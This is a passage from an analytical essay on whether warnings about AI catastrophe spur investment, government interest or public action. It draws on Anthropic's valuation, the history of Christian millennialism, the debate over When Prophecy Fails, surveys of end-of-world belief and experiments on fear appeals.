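The order of events supports them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt in March 2023 and before the one-sentence statement on extinction that May. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in clearing it of blame, but anyone can check the dates.

The dates show only that the warnings of 2023 did not start the boom. Those warnings could still have added to it, and older ones had years to influence people before ChatGPT appeared. Comparing companies is more informative, because Meta's leaders evidently did not need to expect catastrophe to spend heavily. The company spent tens of billions of dollars on AI while LeCun, its chief AI scientist, was ridiculing the idea that AI might kill everyone.

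Mafinyani's more recent example is Anthropic, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026. After the company announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, private trading in its shares implied a value above $1 trillion. He says that Anthropic shipped no product and passed no revenue milestone in between, and concludes that the warning and the government's response to it added more than $600 billion to the company's value.

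Anthropic's financial results may also help explain the rise. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 grew by 1,300% to $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and an adjusted operating loss of $1.8 billion became a profit of $1.6 billion. Along with its warning about Mythos, Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Investors who paid more for the shares that week may have been paying for that ability, and would then have done so even if Anthropic had announced it without a warning.

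Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering in history. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that the company put "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" at the top of the risks in its prospectus. Nobody quoted in the press gave that as a reason to buy. One analyst told WGCU that he had never seen a company grow so fast. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* credits the company's rise to its chatbot, Claude, and its coding tools. Another analyst, in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), thought some buyers were afraid of missing out, and the same article lists doomsday warnings among the market's worries. Lennard also concedes that AI shares fell during the warnings in September. Investors had other worries in both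 months, including the industry's debts, so these falls don't prove that warnings scare investors away.

The closest thing to direct evidence that warnings serve as a sales pitch is an anecdote in Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'*. Chongwei Chen, who runs a small software company, says he has seen executives, whom he doesn't name, openly describe their posts about AI safety as "investor catnip".

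If a warning won investors for Anthropic, they might have moved their money from OpenAI, leaving the industry as a whole with no more to spend. If Sacks is right that Anthropic wants regulations to hold back its competitors, a successful warning would leave fewer companies building the technology. Critics who accuse the warnings of both attracting money and reducing competition are describing opposing effects.

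Once the money arrives, it clearly does speed up the work. Anthropic has promised to spend some $900 billion on computing power, and the share sale will help pay for it. In an interview that Huamani (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, because advanced models help build their successors. He said that Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90 and using the rest of its capacity to build safely. That shows restraint, but it is still 50% faster than before.

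### What governments heard

Mock's example of Hegseth is weaker than it looks. In July 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to the Pentagon on condition that the military did not use it for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human control. According to Oman Observer's *The future we feared is already here*, the Pentagon came to see these conditions as a demand for operational control over the military. The talks broke down over whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse commercial data in bulk, and it turned to OpenAI instead. Hegseth need not have believed that AI was the hinge of history for any of this to happen, since armies dislike suppliers telling them how to use what they have bought. He may have had deeper reasons that he didn't give, but Mock infers them without citing anything Hegseth said.

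The response to Mythos is a better example, because the events were so close together. Three days after Anthropic's announcement, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, held an emergency meeting with the heads of America's largest banks. A week later the Treasury's chief information officer was trying to get access to the model. The warning plainly made officials want the technology, though apparently to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

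Official interest can also slow a company down. When Anthropic released new versions of Mythos in June, the Trump administration put them on an export-control list, and the company had to disable access temporarily. Newport welcomed this as a way of calling Anthropic's bluff. By September he thought the campaign had failed. He writes in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (2026) that people had begun to ask what was going on inside the laboratories instead of applauding the engineers.

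The US government wants to build AI quickly, but the reason it usually gives is competition with China. An official can hold that view without having heard of Eliezer Yudkowsky or his warnings about AI. The warnings may have made Chinese AI seem more frightening, but so did the AI that Chinese companies released.

### When the hype comes true

Marcus and Mock both assume that forecasts of powerful AI were badly wrong. Marcus's essay includes a passage he wrote in the summer of 2025, saying that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists except in menial work. About a year later, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale* (September 2026), Newport still maintained that the companies are many key innovations away from superintelligence. He could be right, but nobody can now reasonably describe talk of powerful AI arriving soon as nothing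 but hype.

The argument that warnings backfire by attracting money to AI doesn't depend on the hype being false. Speeding up a dangerous technology would be a far worse mistake than wasting money on one that doesn't work, which would do little other harm. But investors have less need of warnings to convince them that AI is powerful when they can see it solve famous problems and write software.

### A warning that reached the wrong reader

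At least one person has recorded privately that his enemy's warnings gave him the idea for a weapon. In a message dated 15 April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about biological weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by voicing its worries again and again. The message was on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul in 2001, which had reportedly come from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reports that the two men started a weapons programme in May 1999. It was still struggling when the American-led invasion disrupted it in 2001.

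*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* treats this as a case in which American concern prompted the programme. Other accounts give the warnings a smaller role. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to a Japanese cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition to acquire such weapons, which bin Laden called a religious duty. These accounts can all be true, because a group that already wanted to kill large numbers of people could still have learned from its enemies' speeches which weapon those enemies feared most. AI investors have no such aim, so a warning would have to attract them by suggesting that the technology could be profitable.

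Al-Zawahiri's message is persuasive because he had no motive to flatter or mislead its recipient and gave his reason for the programme before it began. Marcus has no comparable evidence for AI. The closest equivalent would be investment firms' memos explaining their decisions and minutes of meetings where officials decided to fund or acquire AI. These would need to be dated and to show whether the people deciding mentioned the danger or only revenue and China.

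Share prices could also help test this view. Andrews and Farboodi measured how bond yields moved when companies released new models. Researchers could measure how AI share prices moved around warnings that came without a new product, such as the May 2023 statement or Coxon's resignation. An experiment would be cheaper. Researchers could show professional investors an AI company's accounts, add the founder's warning about extinction to half of the copies, and see which group offers more for the shares.

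## The view that the response depends on the kind of ending expected

Fear of catastrophe led physicists to build an atomic bomb in the 1940s, but it led biologists to halt experiments in 1974. One explanation for such differences is that people expect different kinds of ending. Someone who believes God will end the world on a fixed date has no reason to try to prevent it, while someone who believes human beings are about to end it by mistake has a reason to stop them. Someone who expects paradise to follow may want to bring the end about sooner.

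Christians have argued for centuries about how the world will end and who will end it, so their movements provide a long record for testing this idea.

### Mending the world or leaving it

The Book of Revelation describes a thousand-year reign of Christ, the millennium. Premillennialists believe that Christ will return before it begins, and that until then the world will get worse and nobody can fix it. Postmillennialists believe that he will return after the millennium, and that Christians help to bring it about by converting people and improving society.

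Many American Protestants of the early 19th century were postmillennialists. The revivalist Charles Finney said in 1835 that if the church did its duty, the millennium might come to the United States within three years. Many of his converts campaigned against slavery and alcohol. Some postmillennialists also expected great inventions. Samuel Hopkins, a minister and early opponent of slavery, predicted in 1793 that the mechanical arts would improve so much that people would need to work only two or three hours a day.

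But believers could disagree about what counted as an improvement. The historian Jack Maddex found that Presbyterians in the American South also looked forward to a golden age and expected it to include slavery.

Premillennialism gained ground after the Civil War. Its most famous preacher, Dwight Moody, compared the world to a wrecked ship and said that God had given him a lifeboat and told him to save all he could. The comparison implies rescuing people from the world rather than repairing it. Moody had once done relief work among the poor of Chicago, but he said that if he carried a Bible in one hand and a loaf in the other, people always looked first at the loaf. He came to think that relief work distracted them from the gospel.

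Moody had given up on saving the world, but he was not a fatalist. He worked extremely hard to save individual people, and he founded two schools in Massachusetts and a Bible institute in Chicago. Another premillennialist, William Blackstone, petitioned President Benjamin Harrison in 1891 to help Jews return to Palestine, a return he believed the Bible had foretold. More than 400 people signed the petition, including J. P. Morgan and John D. Rockefeller.

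Premillennialists did less social reform, as their doctrine suggests they would, but they were no less active overall. It is also hard to tell whether the doctrine caused them to lose interest in reform. Steady progress towards a golden age became difficult to believe in after the Civil War, and again after the First World War. People who had already despaired of reforming society had a reason to prefer a theology in which such reform was impossible.

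### The Millerites

The Millerites expected the end on a particular day. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in upstate New York, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. When that prediction failed, his followers settled on 22 October 1844. *Doomsday Prophecies That Gripped 19th-Century America* (Kellem, 2026) sets the period's prophecies against a background of sweeping social and technological change. The Millerites made good use of the new technology, and Joshua Himes, a Boston minister who ran their publicity, had millions of copies of their newspapers and pamphlets printed.

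Tens of thousands of people believed Miller. As the day approached, some farmers left their crops in the fields and some shopkeepers closed their shops. Himes and several other leading Millerites had been active abolitionists, and the abolitionist editor William Lloyd Garrison complained that people who used to work for moral causes now talked only about the burning of the world. Their change of priorities made sense if Miller was right, because Christ would free the slaves within months, while a campaign against slavery might take decades.

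Most Millerites drifted away after the Great Disappointment. A minority decided that they had the right date but had misunderstood the event, and that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven that day. They went on to form the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Like the Millerites, the church teaches that Christ will return soon, but it sets no date, so its members can plan for decades. Adventists opened a health institute in Battle Creek, Michigan, in 1866, and now run hospitals and schools all over the world.

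More recently, Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, announced that the end would begin on 21 May 2011. In *The Economics of Faith*, the economists Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered a group of believers prizes payable either before or after that day, to measure how much the date mattered. Someone only pretending to believe should choose the later prize if it is large enough, because only a sincere believer would expect that money to be worthless. The choices did not change with the size of the prizes, and the economists concluded that the beliefs were sincere.

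The believers' indifference to later money is an extreme form of the effect that economists looked for in Cold War savings. Unlike the believers, few people who feared nuclear war were certain of a date.

### When the date passes

The best-known account of what believers do after a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails*, which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter published in 1956. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages. Based on these messages, she predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

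No saucers came, and early on the morning of the 21st Martin announced a new message, which said God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, people who had avoided publicity now went eagerly to the newspapers. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with what one knows. Believers who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could ease the discomfort by persuading others that it was true.

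Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had sought converts well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's most important followers, had sent two press releases about the flood and lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, the group quickly broke up and Martin recanted.

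The researchers also interfered with the group they were studying. Kelly found that they fabricated psychic messages, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the climactic events. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that the researchers and their observers were a third of the group.

The Debrief also quotes a historian of UFO beliefs, Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly's focus on recruitment is too narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after 1954, and Martin's recantation did not plainly admit error. She suggested the promised ascent might have been spiritual, though she later conceded that nobody can predict exact dates. Kelly does not count this as persistence, because only belief in the specific prophecy, or a reinterpretation of it, would support the book's thesis. Gulyas also doubts that the study's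 flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance much.

Other research supports Kelly. Researchers who studied a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s and a Baha'i group around 1980 found no burst of recruiting after their prophecies failed, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times, found that they preached less successfully or less often afterwards. Kelly argues that scholars have overestimated how well such movements survive because the survivors are easier to find. The Adventists, for example, are much better known than the Millerites who left the movement.

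A campaigner who wrongly predicts a catastrophe by a certain year risks little if Festinger was right, since his followers will only become more devoted, but he risks losing them if Kelly is right. People who think AI may kill everyone by 2030 have good reason to say so, but they would probably lose support if that hadn't happened by 2031, even if the danger was still to come.

### Hope as a reason to invent

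People who expect a better world after this one may try to build it. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that religious hope has driven Western technology for about a thousand years. He wrote that medieval monks came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost, and that later Christians saw them as preparation for the millennium. The title page of Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum*, a 1620 book on scientific method, quoted a line from the Book of Daniel predicting that in the last days many would travel and knowledge would increase. Noble found the same hope among engineers of his own time working on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetic engineering. He thought this hope was harmful because people who pursue transcendence neglect ordinary human needs.

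One of his medieval examples, the English friar Roger Bacon, was afraid as well as hopeful. In the 1260s Bacon urged the pope to support the study of nature, partly because he thought the Antichrist would use marvellous inventions to crush enemies and the Church would need to be ready. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about superintelligence, but the adversary he fears is an authoritarian government.

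Noble shows that many inventors described their work in religious terms, but not that they would have invented less without religion. Almost everyone in medieval Europe was a Christian, so inventors there would probably have given Christian reasons for whatever they did. China had printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass before Europe did, and its inventors were not hoping for a Christian millennium. A fair test would compare inventors who expected a golden age with equally educated neighbours who did not.

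In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to copy their minds into machines and intelligence to spread through the universe. Geraci found that both groups of writers felt trapped in a flawed world, expected a radically better one to replace it soon, and looked forward to living there in perfect new bodies. In his view, such promises also helped roboticists win public interest and money.

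The comparison with religious belief fits Yudkowsky less well than Moravec and Kurzweil, who were optimists, because he expects no saved minority and no better world afterwards. Bostrom's view is closer to the religious pattern, since he thinks the same machine might kill everyone or cure ageing.

A prediction's resemblance to religion is also weak evidence about whether it is true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay generally sceptical of technological doom, accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be evaluated separately. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* follows the pattern of an ancient apocalypse. Fire destroys the great cities, and the survivors create a peaceful world government. Wells was wrong about the government but right that people would build atomic bombs. Szilard read the book in 1932, seven years before he began trying to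 warn Roosevelt.

Palladium dates the first widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years just after the First World War. Unlike the Millerites, people with this fear thought humans would be to blame and the outcome was still undecided. The essay says this fear helped create the League of Nations and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building. This fits the view that people restrain themselves when they expect an ending they could cause but could also prevent.

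However, the same kind of fear could support rearmament. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that "the bomber will always get through", and said that the only defence was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did. Britain was taking part in a disarmament conference at the time, but a few years later it was building bombers. Disarmament and rearmament both assumed that people would cause the catastrophe and could prevent it, but they relied on different ways of controlling an enemy.

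### Belief in the Second Coming and climate policy

Surveys can test whether expectations of the end go with particular political views, but the old categories of belief about the end no longer work well for this purpose. In *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?*, Neiheisel and Djupe (2026) argue that since at least the late 1970s Americans' different beliefs about the end have merged into a general sense that it may be near. Theologians still debate the timetable, but most of the public doesn't seem to care. In Neiheisel and Djupe's surveys, 33% of Americans agreed in 2021 that the prophesied end times were beginning, and 29% agreed in 2023. People who agree are more likely to stockpile guns and supplies, which prepares them for a disaster without making it less likely.

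Vance, the US vice president, told a podcaster that the end might be thousands of years or a few months away, and that "we've got a lot of work to do right now". Ronald Reagan, who was also interested in prophecy, was asked about Armageddon in a 1984 presidential debate. He said that nobody knew whether it was a thousand years away or the day after tomorrow, and that he had never said the country should plan for it. Three years later he signed the treaty on medium-range missiles. A leader can evidently believe that God has fixed the end of history and still try to prevent a nuclear war.

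The best-known claim that such beliefs do affect policy comes from the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce. Their 2013 study used a 2007 survey of Americans in which 56% of respondents, including about three in four Republicans, said they believed that Jesus would return to Earth someday. According to HuffPost's *Do Beliefs In The 'Second Coming' Hold Back Climate Change Action?*, this belief reduced the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act on global warming by more than 12 percent, and raised the probability of disagreeing by more than 10 percent. The estimates control for ideology, demographic differences, belief in the Bible's authority and scepticism about the climate. Nature World News (2013) reports that the effect was larger without the adjustments for party, ideology and distrust of the media.

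Barker and Bearce explained the result by time horizons. People who expect the world to end see fewer future generations to protect, just as people who expect to die soon have less reason to save.

The survey question was a poor test of this idea because it did not ask how soon people expected Jesus to return, and the explanation depends on that. Carter (2013), in *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, objects that Christians have professed that Jesus will return since at least the Nicene Creed of 381. A postmillennialist who expected him in ten thousand years, after people had repaired the planet, would have answered yes.

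Robin Veldman, a scholar of religion who spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians about the climate, found a problem with the other question too. Barker and Bearce asked people whether global warming required immediate government action to prevent environmental devastation and catastrophic loss of life. Veldman points out in Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* that someone could reject that statement because he distrusts the government. Many people in her nine focus groups distrusted it. They also thought scientists were predicting the end of the world, and objected that only the Bible could do that.

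Veldman did meet some people whose beliefs about the end seemed to make them indifferent. At a Pentecostal church where the pastor preached that the last days had arrived, a woman said that she did not want polar bears to die, but that their deaths were part of the world ending "like it's supposed to". Another agreed that nobody could stop it. People who expected Jesus to return, but not soon, mostly talked about a duty to look after the Earth. They had not given up on the future, and pointed out that they had bank accounts and sent their children to college. But Veldman saw little sign that they did much for the environment beyond recycling.

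Other research is just as mixed. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon, 2026) cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as the world's renewal rather than its destruction, and who generally cared about the climate.

An experiment by John Kane and Samuel Perry gives firmer evidence on one part of the belief, namely who controls the outcome. They first analysed a survey of more than 5,300 Americans and found that people who thought God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth were less worried about the climate, even after adjusting for religion and politics. They then randomly assigned more than 3,300 other Americans to read one of two invented articles or no article. One reported a consensus among religious scholars that God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future. The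 other was almost identical but said that humanity does.

Springer Nature Communities' *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* reports that people who read an article saying God was in control were less likely to call climate change a major problem or want new policies than people who read one saying humans were in control. The first group was also less likely to take the small step of requesting information about climate change from a government agency. The article about human control had the stronger effect, so much of the difference came from people becoming more concerned when they read that the future was up to them.

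Participants were randomly assigned their articles, so the experiment shows cause and effect in a way that Barker and Bearce's survey could not. But it was not about the end of the world. Believing that God controls the Earth may reassure people that there will be no catastrophe, which is different from expecting one and accepting it.

### Five dimensions of the end

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, measured the parts of end-of-world belief separately. They developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 Americans in a study with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. This sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

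The questionnaire has 25 items, which measure five dimensions:

- how close the end is
- how far human beings will cause it
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal control one has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

A person can score high on both human and divine causes, since God might use a nuclear war to fulfil a prophecy. Most people in every religious group thought humans would play a part in bringing about the end. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect God to cause it and to think it would turn out well. People without a religion expected neither, and thought the end was further away.

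Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take this to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to consider one of five kinds of global risk: economic, such as a debt crisis; environmental, such as natural disasters; geopolitical, such as nuclear war; societal, such as a pandemic; or technological, including AI and disinformation. People rated how serious the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10% of the country's GDP (roughly $3 trillion a year in the United States), imposing martial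 law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more serious and were more willing to support extreme action. Barker and Bearce's argument about time horizons predicts the opposite. "It's not that these believers don't care about the future," Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*. The finding also counts against the view that expecting catastrophe usually makes people give up. But a person who says the world will end in her lifetime may mean that it will end unless somebody acts, and a survey answer cannot show whether she means this or believes that nothing can be done.

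People who expected humans to cause the end of the world rated the risks as more serious. According to UC Irvine's account, they were also more willing to support extreme action, but Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, links human causes only to perceived risk. People who expected God to cause the end were less willing to support extreme action, consistent with Kane and Perry's experiment. Those who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to support it, as one would expect if efficacy matters.

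People who thought the end would be a good thing were more tolerant of the risks but also more willing to take extreme action against them. The researchers could not explain this combination, since someone who looks forward to the apocalypse would seem to have no reason to support spending a tenth of the economy on preventing it. The pattern remained when they adjusted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

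The tolerance is easier to understand than the support for action. Billet suggested to DW that people can bear threats that distress others if they believe they have a part to play and that a utopia will follow. In five studies by the psychologist Uri Lifshin and colleagues, people who believed in an immortal soul found it easier to accept scenarios in which the world ends. Lifshin told PsyPost that the belief protects them psychologically.

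The choice of extreme actions may explain the rest. Someone who welcomes the end of the present order might like the idea of overthrowing the government for its own sake, whatever the risk, but be much less keen on spending 10% of GDP to preserve that order. Combining all three actions into a single score would hide this difference.

According to StudyFinds, the five dimensions together accounted for about 15% of the variation in how serious people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These beliefs were among the strongest predictors in the study, though they left most of the differences between people unexplained.

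The survey also shows only which attitudes go together. Billet and his colleagues adjusted for neuroticism and political conservatism, among other traits, but a tendency to see danger everywhere could still make someone both expect the end and rate a debt crisis as severe. The influence could also run the other way, if reading a lot about nuclear weapons or AI leads people to conclude that the end is near. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that the Canadians in the pilot studies did not answer the questions about responding to risks, so these results come from one country.

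The survey divided 1,409 people among five risks, so only about 280 considered technology, and that category combined AI with disinformation. The researchers also did not ask whether anyone should build or halt a particular technology. A person who would spend a tenth of the economy on the danger from AI would give the same answer whether they wanted to fund safety research, pay inspectors to enforce a worldwide ban, or build an American superintelligence before China has one.

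## Do warnings of catastrophe move the public to act?

Researchers can test whether warnings make people careful or fatalistic by showing a frightening message to some people and not to others. They have done this for decades with health risks, and more recently with climate change and AI.

### Frightening messages about health and the climate

In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of fear appeals that covered 127 papers and more than 27,000 participants. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none at all. On average, the frightened group's attitudes, intentions and behaviour were 0.29 standard deviations closer to what the message recommended. This is a small effect. It means that a randomly chosen person from the frightened group would have about a 58% chance of being closer to the recommendation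 than a randomly chosen person from the other group, compared with 50% if frightening messages did nothing.

Fear appeals worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, as Witte's model predicts. But Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired, even when the message offered no remedy. They also found that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones.

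*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics, including the psychologist Gerjo Kok, argue that frightening messages make people defensive and rarely work. In 2013 Kok and two colleagues published a stricter meta-analysis, limited to experiments that varied both the threat and people's efficacy and measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. So the disagreement is partly about whether a change in attitude counts as success.

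Few researchers check whether frightening messages change what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, concludes that such messages generally improved people's attitudes to vaccines and their intention to get vaccinated. Only one of the 54 articles measured whether people got the vaccine. In that experiment, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening content, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

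In the broadest test, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tried 11 climate interventions suggested by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The gloomiest one, designed to stir up negative emotions, raised people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12.1%, more than any other. The effects on opinions were much smaller. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. The interventions mostly worked on people who weren't already sceptical about climate change.

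Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, picking out numbers from long lists. None of the interventions made people do more of this, and several made them do less. Some people may have run out of patience, since interventions such as writing a letter to the future also took effort.

The gloomy message was very successful at getting people to share it, but such messages could spread widely without leading people to make much effort. Still, citizens influence AI mostly by voting and supporting policies, so small changes in opinion may matter more for AI than for the climate.

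### Warnings about AI compared with no warning

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested the effect of fear and hope in warnings about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles, each explaining that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article described only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

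The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it as extremely low was two thirds smaller than in the control group. This article also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

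All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. Readers who felt more afraid were also more likely to support regulation, so hope wasn't simply a better motive than fear. The hopeful article seems to have done well because its readers found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work.

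This fits the view that people act on a warning when they believe in the remedy. However, Johanna did not vary that belief separately, and people who already like regulation may be more likely to say it works. Feeling hopeful was also associated with less support for a pause. A campaigner who wants a pause may therefore need a more frightening message than one who wants a regulator.

People who read either the frightening article or the hopeful one were slightly more inclined than the control group to look for more information about AI risk and to talk about it with others. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the frightening article made people give up. However, the experiment measured only stated intentions. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she used just one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could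 explain the results.

Lennard calls talk of extinction a distraction from the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same for each topic.

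Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they came to think AI more capable of causing those harms too. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms somewhat lower, as Lennard would expect, but this result was borderline statistically significant and did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

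These experiments can't show whether talk of extinction distracts institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such talk could still affect which problems get funding, expertise and regulators' attention, even if ordinary readers can worry about two things at once. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article doesn't report how many signed.

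Longer arguments can have larger effects, at least on people who choose to hear them. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the hour-long Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and matched the answers of 89 who responded both times. Their mean estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose by six points. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from a few wide ranges and 54 of the 89 stayed in the same one.

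People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of those 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The study had no control group, and participants may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who had just spoken to them and also co-wrote the study. The survey had no question about whether anyone planned to do anything.

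### Extinction compared with other harms

In a study for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, Trippenbach and three colleagues wrote three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Two of the four researchers worked at the foundation and two at other organisations. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, and asked which message in each set would make them most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

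Messages about jobs ranked first, messages about children second, and messages about existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people do not dismiss every large disaster.

Trippenbach and his colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The ranking doesn't test any of them, and the first is hard to reconcile with other evidence in the same paper. Public interest in regulating AI, measured by internet searches, rose when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those stories also remind readers of death,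 though parents can easily imagine them happening.

Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, got a similar result in March 2026 from a randomised trial that tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. The lab reports in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last. Anger, rather than fear, was the emotion most closely associated with action.

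*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* is a 2026 post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to talk about harms closer to home. It reports that environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The post says that people were also more willing to act when a harm was already happening or when they were concerned for others.

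In an experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages about AI's effects on the environment increased support for regulating AI, which is some evidence for the environmental result. But the experiment did not test warnings about extinction, so it can't show which warning works better.

### Why extinction can raise concern and still come last

The studies seem to disagree about whether warnings of extinction work, but they compared those warnings with different things.

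| Study | Extinction warning compared with | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna | no warning | opinions and intentions | more concern and more support for regulation and a pause |
| Hoes and Gilardi | no headlines | opinions | more concern about catastrophe |
| Kestin and Soares | the same people's earlier answers | opinions | higher estimates of the risk |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 15 messages on other themes | which message people said would make them act | last of six themes |
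| Social Change Lab | ten other arguments | willingness to act | last of 11 arguments |

Suppose that five people in a hundred would write to a politician about AI without any prompting, eight would after reading about extinction, and twelve would after reading about jobs. The extinction warning would do well in an experiment like Johanna's because it leads more people to write, but it would still rank below the jobs message if the two were compared. In Seismic's test, one theme had to come first and another last, whether all six were persuasive or none would have made anybody act.

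Research on health messages also shows that fear can work better than nothing without being the best choice. Tannenbaum's meta-analysis found that frightening messages worked better than milder ones or no message. But *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites another meta-analysis, of 93 studies, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the harms of failing to prevent it.

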